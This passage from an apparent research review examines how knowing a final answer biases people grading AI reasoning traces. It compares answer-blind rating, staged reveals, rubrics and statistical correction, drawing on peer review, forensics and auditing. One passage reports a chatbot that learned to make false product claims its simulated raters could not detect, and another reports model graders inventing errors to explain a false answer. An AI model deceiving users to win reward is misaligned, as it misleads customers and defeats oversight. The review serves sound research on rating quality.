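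Training a reward model only on verdicts lowered its rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21 and raised the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other from 18% to 62%. Wang, Liu and colleagues then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching the human reasons, which raised consistency to 0.37. A model trained with the resulting reward model scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only version. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the reward model began giving verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

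Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found the same problem using people's written critiques. When they chose the better response, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique 26.1% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 33.6%, and a specialized reward model with 7 billion parameters 44.2%. The researchers gave their own reward model a bonus when its verdict was right and its critique resembled the human one. This raised its average score on seven benchmarks from 0.616 to 0.634 (the paper reports 0.648, but the seven scores it lists average 0.634). Model judges preferred the final responses of a model trained with this reward model 52.3% of the time, and those of a model trained with a verdict-only version 39.4% of the time.

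When Wang, Wang and colleagues gave the critique bonus on only the part of the data that had human critiques, the reward model did worse than with no bonus. They blame the inconsistent rewards. Developers who can afford only a few answer-blind ratings might have similar trouble if they add them to a large set of ordinary ones, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Where the harm may be small

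Biased ratings can do little harm if traces with flawed reasoning but right answers are rare. In the version of the double-payment example where raters pass 30% of these traces, the bias adds 0.12 to the average reward if these traces make up 40% of the total, but only 0.006 if they make up 2%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues found that right answers reached through flawed reasoning were extremely rare on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. They argue that a mathematics problem has so many possible answers that flawed reasoning seldom produces the right one, whereas it is easy to guess the right choice between two responses. The results of Ding and colleagues fit this explanation, since flawed reasoning was much more common behind right answers on the multiple-choice test than on the mathematics tests.

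However, a model graded the MATH-500 solutions and may have missed some flaws. The experts who labelled ProcessBench also found flawed reasoning behind right answers far more often on hard problems than on easy ones. Biased ratings probably matter little for easy problems with numerical answers and much more for multiple-choice questions and problems near the limit of what a model can solve.

### No direct test with human raters

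No published study appears to have trained one model on ratings from people who knew the final answers and another on ratings from people who did not. The evidence that biased human ratings harm a trained model is therefore indirect. It comes from studies that used answer-based rewards, automatic labels or model graders, whose errors may differ from those of human raters.

The closest experiment found that showing raters the outcome helped. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two shopping chatbots on ratings from a model playing a customer. The simulated customer rated one chatbot right after the conversation, and the other after learning whether the product met its needs. The researchers then tested both chatbots with 200 people. Those who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings regretted their decisions 64% of the time, compared with 23% for the other. Both groups were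 about equally satisfied before they learned how their purchases turned out.

Knowing the outcome helped because the chatbot trained on immediate ratings had learned to make false product claims that the simulated customer could not detect during the conversation. The ratings were also the only part of the reward that could reflect how a purchase turned out. When developers train a model to reason, the reward usually already reflects the outcome through a check of the final answer.

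## Hiding or delaying the final answer

If knowing the answer distorts how people grade reasoning, the obvious remedy is to hide it, at least until they have judged the steps. None of the several ways to do this hides the answer completely. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned graders of model reasoning to one of these methods or to ordinary rating. The best evidence that hiding an outcome could help comes from scientific peer review.

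### Reviewers who saw different results

In 2008 and 2009, researchers sent reviewers for two orthopaedics journals a made-up clinical trial report containing deliberate errors. The report had two versions, which were identical except that one reported a positive result and the other reported no difference. Each of 238 reviewers received one version at random, and 210 returned a review.

| | Positive result | No difference |
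|---|---|---|
| Recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average number of planted errors found | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Average score for the methods | 8.24 | 7.53 |

Reviewers might reasonably prefer to publish a positive result, but that doesn't justify finding half as many errors or scoring the same methods higher. Their task resembles grading a reasoning trace, since they were experts looking for flaws in a written argument. But every reviewer saw a result, so the experiment can't show whether the positive result made reviewers more lenient or the other result made them stricter.

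The effect is less clear for real papers. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* found that the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for studies with positive results, after adjusting for quality and other characteristics. The 95% confidence interval, from 0.87 to 1.96, includes both no effect and nearly doubled odds.

Some journals have tried hiding a study's results from editors and reviewers. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) announced a pilot at *BMC Psychology* in which they would first judge a paper on its rationale and methods alone. According to Grant in *The Scientist*, the journal would accept papers in principle at that stage, and planned a later trial that would randomly assign papers to results-free or ordinary review. Neither source reports findings. *Results-free Peer Review*, a blog post by the publishing-services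 company Enago, says that a 2015 pilot at another journal encouraged referees to focus on theory and design, but made null findings hard to interpret.

A journal can remove a study's results and leave the methods intact, because the methods don't determine the results. The final answer is much harder to hide in a reasoning trace because it follows from the steps.

### Withholding the reference answer

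The simplest approach is to give raters the problem and the trace, but no reference answer or worked solution. Raters then can't compare the last line with the reference answer, or mark down a valid method because the worked solution uses a different one. Sun and colleagues had people grade solutions this way, but did not include a comparison group that saw the answers.

Raters who aren't shown the reference answer can still solve the problem themselves. Many could do so on the grade-school problems, where about four in five of the participants' own attempts were correct. But participants spent less time grading a solution than solving a problem, so many of them probably didn't work out every answer. On research-level physics, fewer raters could solve the problem, but more would need help to judge the steps.

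Partial blinding may still be worthwhile. *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* describes a randomized trial that hid authors' identities from reviewers. The blinding succeeded for 73% of reviewers, and reviews of the blinded manuscripts scored 3.5 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.1 for the others. The trial did not hide the papers' findings, so it is only loosely relevant to traces. A project can check how many raters were really blind by asking them after each verdict what they think the answer is and how sure they are.

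### Cutting off the end of the trace

Raters without a reference answer still see the model's own final answer, which they may recognise as right or impossible. Deleting that line prevents this only if the earlier steps don't reveal the answer. In the problem about the rolls, deleting the final "38" leaves the step 48 − 10 = 38. Lightman and colleagues show a labelling screen where the last step is 5x = 6x − 14, from which anyone comfortable with algebra can see that the answer is 14.

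Deleting more steps from the end of a trace hides the answer better but also hides more errors. If the first error is equally likely to occur at any step of a ten-step trace, cutting the last two steps hides it 20% of the time. Some flaws are visible only at the end. In the physics trace about the violin mute, a rater who never saw the conclusion could easily miss that the model had argued about the wrong quantity.

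Raters therefore have to commit to a verdict on the earlier steps before grading the missing ones. This method appears to be untested on people grading model reasoning.

### Showing one step at a time

Raters can also judge each step before they see the next, so that the end of the trace can't affect how they rate the early steps. They may still work out the answer for themselves, and the last few steps will usually reveal it.

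Lightman and colleagues came close to this design in an early phase that produced about 5% of PRM800K. Raters judged several possible next steps, and the solution continued from one they had approved. Because the solution was unfinished, its final answer couldn't sway the raters, although they did know the reference answer. Results-free review can work the same way. Political scientists writing in *Good Authority* say that having their study reviewed before they carried it out made its design considerably sounder.

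This phase of PRM800K was slow, and raters spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. Comparing its labels with those from the main phase also can't show whether hiding the ending changed the labels, because about 85% of its solutions ended correctly, compared with 13% in the main phase.

False alarms are another drawback of judging steps separately. If a rater wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, a sound trace with ten steps has an 18% chance of receiving at least one bad mark (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Raters also lose the context that later steps provide. The model graders that Yeadon and colleagues tested did slightly worse when judging step by step than when judging the whole trace.

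### Recording a verdict before revealing the answer

Another approach is to delay the answer. The rater grades the trace without the reference answer, marks the first error and says how sure they are. The software saves this verdict, reveals the answer, and saves any revision separately. The answer can't alter the first verdict, and the project team can see what the rater changed after the reveal.

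Raters may still solve the problem before giving their first verdict. They may also read less carefully if they expect a second chance, or stick to their first verdict. The main drawback is the time needed for a second look.

Fingerprint examiners already work in a similar order. In *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations*, examiners marked the features of the unidentified print and recorded whether it was good enough to use before they saw the known print. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on this order partly because of the Mayfield case, in which it had matched a print to the wrong man.

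Examiners may find features in the unidentified print because they have seen them in the known one. Other information can sway them too. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after being led to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Some of those judgements might have changed on a second look anyway.

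The original form of this procedure, called sequential unmasking, lets examiners change anything after the reveal as long as they document it. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, object that documenting a biased change doesn't prevent it. They suggest limiting the number of changes, letting examiners add to their first analysis but not delete from it, or requiring a second, blind examiner to review any change to a confident judgement. Their letter reports no test of these proposals.

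Applied to traces, the rule against deletions would let raters flag new errors after seeing the final answer but not withdraw earlier flags. Raters could then not excuse an error they had flagged because the answer was right, but they also could not withdraw flags they had made by mistake. In tests by Yeadon and colleagues, revealing the answer led model graders to withdraw mistaken flags more often than correct ones, so a complete ban on withdrawals would probably be too strict, and a second blind rater seems a better safeguard.

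*Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a later version of the method, which orders information by how biasing, objective and relevant it is. For a trace, that would mean showing the problem and the steps first, then the reference answer, and any worked solution last.

Rosset and colleagues used similar staging when people rated AI output on web tasks. The raters gave their own verdicts before seeing those of an automatic verifier. After they saw its verdicts, their agreement with it on outcomes rose from κ = 0.39 to 0.63, though some may have deferred to it.

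In *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026), three of the researchers answered questions about what characters in short stories knew, believed or felt. They chose an answer and noted their evidence before seeing the reasons offered for each option, and any later revision was saved separately. This stopped a persuasive reason from influencing their first answer. But they had already settled on an answer when they judged the reasons, which is the situation that answer-blind rating tries to avoid. To protect the grading of steps, raters would have to judge the reasoning before choosing an answer.

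Chung and colleagues' questions about each reason are more useful for grading traces. Annotators said whether the story supported the reason and, separately, whether the reason would support its answer if it were true. Two annotators agreed on the first question for 86% of 374 reasons and on the second for 95%. A rater grading a trace could likewise say whether each statement is true and whether it follows from the earlier ones, which might make gaps harder to overlook. All the annotators worked in stages, so the study can't show whether the order improved their judgements.

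### Giving steps and answers to different raters

In some forensic laboratories, a case manager knows the details of the investigation but keeps irrelevant ones from the examiner. A rating project could similarly have one group grade the steps without ever seeing a reference answer, while other people or a program check the final answers. The step graders could not then revise a verdict to fit the reference answer, though they could still work out the answer themselves.

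Judging the process separately from the outcome takes little extra work in mathematics, because a program can usually check the answer. For web tasks, a second group of people would have to judge the outcome. Rosset and colleagues had the same raters judge both, so they didn't test this separation, and no other study of model reasoning seems to have done so.

Raters can also guess whether an answer is correct from how the traces were chosen, as they could in the main phase of PRM800K, where most answers were wrong. Researchers who want blind ratings should use an ordinary mixture of right and wrong answers, or at least not tell raters how they chose the traces.

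### Planting check items with altered answers

Check items are traces with known errors, mixed in with the others to test raters. Lightman and colleagues included 10 to 20 such problems in each round of the main phase. To detect outcome bias, a project needs pairs of traces with the same error but different final answers.

For the problem about the rolls, a study could show half the raters 6 × 8 = 46 followed by 46 − 10 = 36, and the other half the same first line followed by 46 − 10 = 38. The second version reaches the right answer through an extra error, but both share the first error. If raters miss that first error more often when the trace ends in 38, the right answer is the likely reason. The trace that correctly works out 38 and then gives 83 can be used to check for the opposite mistake, because a rater who marks one of its calculations as wrong is probably reasoning backwards from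 the answer.

The peer-review experiment used the same basic method, but no project seems to have tried it on people grading model reasoning. The method needs many ratings. With 100 ratings of each version, a project has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 20 percentage points. With 200 of each, it has the same chance of detecting a difference of about 14 points. It would often miss smaller biases.

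The shuffled and incomplete solutions made by Sun and colleagues could also serve as check items, since they keep the right answer but contain the kind of gaps people often miss. Another option is to leave the trace unchanged and show raters a false reference answer, as Yeadon and colleagues did with models. This deceives the raters, who may stop trusting reference answers if they find out. The project also has to keep the resulting labels out of its training data.

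### What raters lose without the answer

The main objection to hiding the answer is that seeing it helps raters catch errors, including their own. Lightman and colleagues supplied the answer for this reason. Forensic scientists have had the same argument about contextual information. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a persistent claim that context makes examiners' decisions more accurate, and counters it with Thompson's finding that a lower threshold can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

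A trusted answer helped the model graders tested by Yeadon and colleagues mainly with traces that had wrong answers. It raised the share of these traces that the graders flagged from about 65% to 95%. Among flawed traces with right answers, the share flagged fell from 52% to 44%, a drop that could be due to chance. A project could therefore get most of the benefit by revealing the trusted answer only when the trace's answer is wrong.

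The table applies these rates to the 1,000 invented traces used earlier. It assumes that revealing a wrong answer after a blind verdict helps as much as showing it from the start, which was roughly true for the models.

| | Blind | Answer shown from the start | Blind first, then only wrong answers revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed traces with wrong answers that graders flag (of 225) | 146 | 214 | 214 |
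| Flawed traces with right answers that graders flag (of 75) | 39 | 33 | 39 |
| Sound traces with right answers that graders flag by mistake (of 665) | 229 | 162 | 229 |

Raters catch slightly more flawed traces when the answer is delayed than when it is shown from the start, but they also reject 67 more sound ones. A developer who prefers fewer false alarms can ignore the flags that blind raters were least sure of. This would have much the same effect as showing the answer, which mainly lowered the models' threshold for passing traces with right answers.

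Seeing the answer also helps graders locate errors. On 19 flawed traces where the physicists, the models that helped with labelling and the final label all agreed on the first error, graders located it 38% of the time when blind and 63% with the trusted answer. When they gave a blind verdict and then saw the answer, they located it 69% of the time, so delaying the answer doesn't seem to lose this benefit.

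All these figures come from models grading physics. People might benefit more than models do from seeing the answer when they grade traces that reach it, for instance by noticing that they had misread the problem.

### A two-stage protocol for 1,000 traces

A project could combine these methods as follows:

1. Remove the line that states the final answer from each trace, but keep all the steps so that raters can grade them. Mix in 50 check items that contain a known error but reach the right answer.
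2. Have two raters grade each trace separately without the reference answer. They say whether it is sound, mark the first error, and record their confidence and what they think the answer is.
3. If they disagree about whether an ordinary trace is sound, have a third blind rater decide.
4. Save these verdicts, then restore the final line and reveal the reference answer for every trace with a wrong answer, all the check items, and 100 randomly chosen traces with right answers. The original two raters grade these again.
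5. Have the original raters reconsider another 100 traces with right answers without seeing the reference answer, to measure how often people change their minds anyway.

The number of ratings depends on how often answers are wrong and how often raters disagree. The table uses the 260 wrong answers in the invented collection and, from the physics pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, the 14% disagreement about errors. The annotators in that pilot knew the answers, so blind raters might disagree more often.

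| Task | Traces | Ratings of each | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First blind verdicts | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| Third blind rater | 140 | 1 | 140 |
| Second verdicts on traces with wrong answers | 260 | 2 | 520 |
| Second verdicts on traces with right answers, after the reveal | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Second verdicts on traces with right answers, without a reveal | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Check items, before and after the reveal | 50 | 4 | 200 |
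| Total | | | 3,260 |

An ordinary project with two raters per trace and the same rate of disagreement would need 2,140 ratings, so the protocol needs about 52% more. The extra work is smaller if raters give their second verdicts while they still remember the trace. If a second verdict takes a third as long as a first, the work increases by about 21%.

For traces with right answers, the blind verdict becomes the training label, and the second verdict is used only to measure the effect of seeing the answer. For traces with wrong answers, the second verdict becomes the label. Raters should have to either name a specific false step or say that all the steps are sound and only the final line is wrong. Otherwise they may invent an error to explain the wrong answer, as the model graders did when they saw a false reference answer.

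Getting raters to agree on the exact location of the first error would take more ratings. If raters chose the same step only 43% of the time, as in the physics pilot, about 148 of the 260 traces with wrong answers would need a third rater, bringing the total to about 3,400 ratings.

The check items matter because nobody knows in advance which ordinary traces have right answers but hidden flaws. If a rater withdraws a flag from an ordinary trace after learning that its answer is right, the flag may have been a mistake, whereas withdrawing a correct flag from a check item is known to be an error. The 100 ordinary traces with right answers are included so that raters don't learn to assume that every right answer revealed in this stage belongs to a flawed trace.

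Raters give 200 second verdicts on those 100 traces and 200 on the 100 they reconsider without the answer. This is roughly enough to distinguish a 12% rate of changed verdicts from a 4% rate. Researchers who want only labels could leave out both groups and the check items, reducing the total to 2,660 ratings, but they would not find out whether their raters excuse errors when they know the answer is right.

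## Rubrics, instructions and statistical correction

Hiding the final answer requires extra ratings and seldom works completely. It would take less work to let raters see the answer and either tell them what to value or correct their grades afterwards. No published experiment seems to have tested either method on people grading model reasoning, so most of the evidence comes from physics teaching, auditing and law.

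### A rubric for physics teaching assistants

In *Physics graduate teaching assistants' beliefs about a grading rubric*, Yerushalmi, Sayer and colleagues (2017) had 15 new teaching assistants grade the two solutions to the whirling-stone problem described earlier. Both solutions reach the right answer, but the detailed one shows two errors that cancel out, and the brief one has no explanation.

The 10-point rubric favoured explained reasoning, with 2 points for describing the problem, 2.5 for naming and justifying the physics principles, 3 for applying them properly, 1 for the mathematics and 1.5 for evaluating the result. A reasonable answer earned the full 1.5 points for evaluation even if the student had not checked it, so the rubric gave some credit for the outcome.

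The assistants first graded the solutions without the rubric, discussed their marks in class, and then graded them again with the rubric. At the end of the semester, they graded the same solutions once more without it. The researchers also applied the rubric themselves.

| | Before the rubric | With the rubric | Researchers, with the rubric | End of semester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed solution | 7.93 | 7.98 | 6.5 | 8.16 |
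| Brief solution | 7.07 | 6.07 | 4.0 | 7.65 |

While the assistants were using the rubric, it increased the detailed solution's lead from 0.86 to 1.91 points, still below the researchers' 2.5. By the end of the semester, the lead was only 0.51. These averages are imprecise because there were so few assistants, but they show no sign of a lasting change.

Most of the difference between the assistants' and the researchers' scores on the brief solution came from credit for explanations that the student never wrote. The solution neither names nor justifies any principles, yet 73% of the assistants gave credit for naming useful ones and 60% for justifying them. If they gave full credit for both, this added about 1.7 points to their average score, out of a total difference of 2.07.

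*The challenges of changing teaching assistants' grading practices* (Marshman, Sayer and colleagues, 2018), a fuller account of the study, reports the same pattern for a second problem, about a roller coaster. Of the assistants, 73% wrote that the rubric encouraged good problem-solving, but 53% found it inflexible or disliked taking marks off when the answer was right. One said that in most practical cases "the correct answer should be more important" than the process. Another was sure that a student who wrote a brief quiz answer had done part of the work "in his mind". Several had seldom lost marks for unexplained work when they were students.

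Seven assistants preferred the detailed solution at the start and six at the end, and only one switched their preference from one solution to the other. Marshman, Sayer and colleagues suggest that the assistants might have accepted the rubric more readily if they had helped write it or used it in their own courses.

A company can require its raters to use a rubric and check that they do. That might keep them from returning to old habits, but the assistants gave credit for missing explanations even with the rubric in front of them. A project could make raters copy out the sentence that justifies a step before giving credit for it. The study can't show how much the right answer influenced the assistants, because both solutions reached the right answer.

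### How a rubric divides the marks

The table shows how four kinds of rubric might treat the trace about the rolls that contains the steps 6 × 8 = 46 and 46 − 10 = 38.

| Rubric | Likely result | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | Anything from no marks to nearly full marks | Each rater decides how much the answer counts |
| Separate scores for steps and answer | Low for the steps, full marks for the answer | The answer may still influence the score for the steps |
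| First error, with a written reason | Step 1, because 6 × 8 is 48 | Raters may overlook gaps, which contain no false statement |
| Required steps ticked off | No steps ticked | Valid solutions by other routes lose marks |

Scoring the answer and the reasoning separately helps only if raters can keep the two judgements apart. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed people an interview with a college instructor who acted either warm or cold. Those who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. A right answer might similarly improve a rater's opinion of the reasoning, even on a form that scores the answer separately.

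Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, combined separate scores with a list of required steps. They compiled 150 mathematics problems and listed between 2 and 10 essential steps for each. Three annotators then graded each model's trace out of 10:

score = 7 × (required steps covered ÷ required steps listed) + 3 if the answer is right − penalties

The annotators could take off up to 1 point each for repetition, an early error and a lack of rigour.

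Under this formula, a right answer is worth as much as 43% of the required steps. If a problem has five required steps, a trace that covers two and guesses the right answer gets 5.8 before penalties, while one that covers three and ends in a wrong answer gets 4.2. Training on the total would reward the weaker reasoning even if the annotators graded the steps without bias. Developers can avoid this by keeping the step and answer scores separate.

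Separate scores also let researchers look for poor reasoning behind right answers. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues did this using a model judge's scores for the reasoning alone, not the annotators' marks. Of 996 traces with right answers, 66 (6.6%) scored 3 or less out of 10, which they call "lucky guesses".

The description of the 66 traces may be too harsh for some of them. The judge's score is based on the share of valid steps, minus up to 5 points for an early error and up to 3 for differing in length from the reference solution. A trace with 50% more steps than the reference loses all 3 points. A trace with eight valid steps out of ten could therefore score 0 if it was too long and its first step was wrong. But a trace with no invalid steps can't score below 7, so the judge must have found at least one invalid step in each of the 66.

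### Valid solutions that skip the required steps

Having raters tick off a list of required steps could help them notice missing steps, the flaw people overlook most often. However, a solver may not need every step on the list.

For the problem about the rolls, the list of required steps might be 6 × 8 = 48 and 48 − 10 = 38. A model could instead reason that 10 rolls are one full box plus 2 more, so the baker has 5 boxes less 2 rolls, or 5 × 8 − 2 = 38. This reasoning is sound, but a strict rater would tick neither step. The trace would score 3 out of 10 under the formula above, the same as a bare guess of 38.

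Zheng, Zhai and colleagues suspect that their model judge had this problem. Its agreement with the annotators was lower when it used the list of steps (κ = 0.436) than when it had only the right answer (κ = 0.608), perhaps because people recognise valid solutions that use other steps.

However, the annotators' totals included the 3 points for the answer. The judge without the list also had instructions to recheck its verdicts whenever a trace's answer was wrong. Both could have raised agreement without making the judge any better at assessing the steps.

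Rubric writers could list the facts a solution must establish instead of particular calculations, or let raters mark that a valid alternative replaced a step. The second option gives raters more discretion, though, and a correct final answer could influence how they use it.

### Warnings and other instructions

The simplest instruction warns raters that a right answer does not prove the reasoning is sound. Most raters probably know this already, and knowing it may not be enough. In the studies of medical decisions, some people said outcomes should not count but used them anyway. Model graders that received such a warning along with the answer caught no more flaws in reasoning that reached right answers than blind graders did.

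Research on auditing suggests that the wording of instructions matters. Simply warning evaluators that outcomes could bias them helped only slightly. Outcomes influenced them significantly less when the instructions stressed that using outcomes this way was unsound, or that the evaluation was a serious matter. Timing may matter too. In a legal experiment, people prompted about hindsight bias before they heard the evidence showed significantly less of it.

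A warning could also make raters harsher on every trace without making them better at finding flaws, so any test of a warning needs to include sound traces with right answers as well as flawed traces.

Other instructions are meant to change how people think about the outcome. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń told people about a strawberry farmer who spent money on her workers' kitchens instead of flood protection. In one version no flood came, and in the other a flood killed three people. They tried three ways to reduce the flood's effect on how much people blamed the farmer and wanted to punish her. The table gives the size of that effect (d) with and without each remedy.

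| Remedy | Blame, without | Blame, with | Punishment, without | Punishment, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the risk before learning the outcome | 0.70 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| Reading both endings, then learning which one happened | 0.94 | 0.48 | 1.22 | 0.44 |
| Hearing an expert put the risk at 5% | 0.70 | 0.38 | 1.18 | 0.63 |

Estimating the risk first made no statistically significant difference. Reading both endings clearly reduced the effect on punishment, but the evidence that it reduced the effect on blame was weaker (p = 0.066). The expert's figure removed the effect on people's estimates of the risk, but some of the effect on blame remained. More than half of the participants put the risk above 5% despite what the expert had said.

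A rating project could adapt the two more promising remedies by asking raters whether they would still accept a step if the final answer had been wrong, and by telling them how often right answers to similar problems come from flawed reasoning. Neither remedy seems to have been tested on reasoning traces, and blaming someone for deaths is very different from checking a calculation.

### Written reasons, accountability and training

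Auditors similarly tend to give junior staff lower ratings for investigating a suspicious figure if the investigation finds nothing wrong. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) asked 89 experienced auditors to rate a fictional junior who had noticed that a division's revenue was growing while its workforce shrank by a fifth, and had gone over budget to investigate. On a scale from −5 to 5, the auditors gave an average rating of 3.26 when the investigation uncovered a misstatement and 1.65 when it did not.

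Brazel and colleagues tried to shrink this gap by adding a note to the budget file that explained why the extra work was justified. The gap was 1.68 points with the note and 1.54 without it. Earlier attempts by some of the same researchers, such as having Sam consult the supervisor more, had also failed.

The study is too small to rule out a useful effect. By the reported figures, the 95% interval for the note's effect runs from shrinking the gap by about 1.3 points to widening it by about 1.6. Finding a misstatement also benefits the audit team, so it may deserve some extra credit in a rating of overall performance. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect that a clearly explained trace will stop raters from relying on its answer.

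Brazel and colleagues suggest that holding raters accountable might work better. In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability*, students rated simulated employees whose true performance the researchers had set in advance. Students who had to justify their ratings in writing were more accurate. But when the researchers said that previous ratings had been too low, the accountable students gave higher ratings than the others. Accountability may therefore push raters towards the ratings they think a project's managers want. If those managers also trust right answers too much, accountability could increase the raters' bias towards reasoning that ends in a right answer.

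Two other studies found less benefit from giving reasons. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports the finding in its title. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) asked 239 professional and 372 lay judges in Sweden to assess whether a witness's previous conviction affected his credibility. Giving reasons for and against reduced bias slightly among the professionals and not at all among the lay judges, though neither group was very biased to begin with.

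Training has worked better for some other biases. In *Debiasing Decisions*, a single session with a video or computer game reduced six of them, including confirmation bias, with medium to large effects. Outcome bias was not one of the six. A course for raters would also have to teach them to find flaws, since a rater who no longer assumes that a right answer means sound reasoning may still overlook a missing step.

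### Correcting the ratings afterwards

If raters can't ignore the answer, a project can try to estimate its effect and remove it. Wang, Stelmakh and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations*, developed a method for course ratings, which tend to be higher from students who got better grades. They treat each rating as a sum:

rating = true quality + outcome bias + noise

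The method assumes only that bias rises with the student's grade. It then chooses values for quality and bias that make this expression as small as possible:

sum of (rating − quality − bias)² + λ × sum of bias²

When λ is 0, the method attributes as much of the variation as it can to bias. When λ is very large, it treats all the variation as noise and estimates a course's quality as its average rating. The ratings alone don't show the right balance, so the researchers choose the λ that best predicts held-out ratings. They prove that, under certain conditions and with enough ratings, this recovers the true quality when there is only bias or only noise. For the usual mixture of the two, they rely on simulations and experiments.

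This method doesn't transfer easily to traces, because it compares ratings from students who got different grades in the same course, and a trace has only one final answer. If everyone who rates the trace knows whether that answer is right, a high rating could reflect either good reasoning or outcome bias.

Check items can supply the missing comparison. The project prepares two versions of each flawed trace, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer, and randomly chooses which version each rater sees. The difference between a rater's average scores for the right-answer and wrong-answer versions is that rater's outcome coefficient.

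Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, score reasoning from 0 to 10. Both grade the check items, and each also grades a different ordinary trace with a right answer.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Average for check items with wrong answers | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Average for check items with right answers | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Outcome coefficient | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Score for the ordinary trace | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Corrected score | 5.0 | 5.5 |

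The correction puts Ben's trace ahead of Ana's, but that ranking depends on how precisely the project has estimated the coefficients. If each rater graded 20 check items of each version, and scores typically vary by 2 points, the standard error of each coefficient is 0.63, so Ben might have no outcome effect.

The usual solution is to move each estimate towards the average for all raters, and further when it is less certain. Suppose that average is 1.25 and raters' true coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.5. Ana's coefficient then becomes 1.54 and Ben's 0.96. The corrected scores are 5.46 and 5.04, so Ana's trace is ahead again. With 200 items of each version, the scores would be 5.10 and 5.40, and Ben's trace would lead. A project may therefore need hundreds of check items per rater before it can trust individual corrections.

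A number can't be subtracted from a pass-or-fail verdict, but the project can instead weight each verdict by how informative it is. Suppose that, among traces with right answers, Ana and Ben both pass 90% of the sound ones, but Ana passes 60% of the flawed ones and Ben only 30%. A pass from Ana then multiplies the odds that a trace is sound by 1.5, and a pass from Ben multiplies them by 3. A fail from Ana divides the odds by 4, and a fail from Ben divides them by 7.

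If a trace has a 50% chance of being sound before grading, that chance falls to 18% when Ana passes it and Ben fails it, and to 43% when their grades are reversed. A simple vote would treat both cases as ties.

This calculation assumes that the raters make mistakes independently. If both tend to trust right answers, they will often pass the same flawed traces, and their agreement will look more convincing than it should. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, addressed a similar problem in model judges by giving less weight to those whose errors coincided more often than question difficulty would explain. Accuracy was 3.5 percentage points higher than with majority voting. They did not test human raters or correct for outcome bias.

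### When correction fails

A single coefficient for each rater is misleading if the effect varies with difficulty. Suppose a right answer adds 0.5 points to Ana's scores on easy problems and 3.5 on hard ones. If the check items are half easy and half hard, her average coefficient is 2.0. Subtracting 2.0 from her scores for traces with right answers makes them 1.5 points too low on easy problems and 1.5 points too high on hard ones. The remaining bias would favour traces on hard problems, where right answers most often come from flawed reasoning.

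The project could estimate a separate coefficient for each level of difficulty, but it would need many more check items. The errors planted in these items would also have to resemble those that models make. If they are too obvious, raters will catch them whether or not the final answer is correct, and the estimated effect will be too small.

Sound traces cause a different problem. If Ana would give a sound trace 10 out of 10 without knowing the answer, learning that the answer is right can't raise her score. Subtracting 2 points from that score would penalise good reasoning. The project can't exempt sound traces, because it is paying for ratings to find out which ones they are. Weighting passes and fails avoids this problem, since it uses each rater's pass rates for both sound and flawed traces.

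Statistical correction cannot supply a judgement that the rater never made. If a rater stops reading when she sees a right answer and gives every such trace a 7, subtracting 2 points turns them all into 5s. The average may be about right, but the scores still don't distinguish sound traces from flawed ones.
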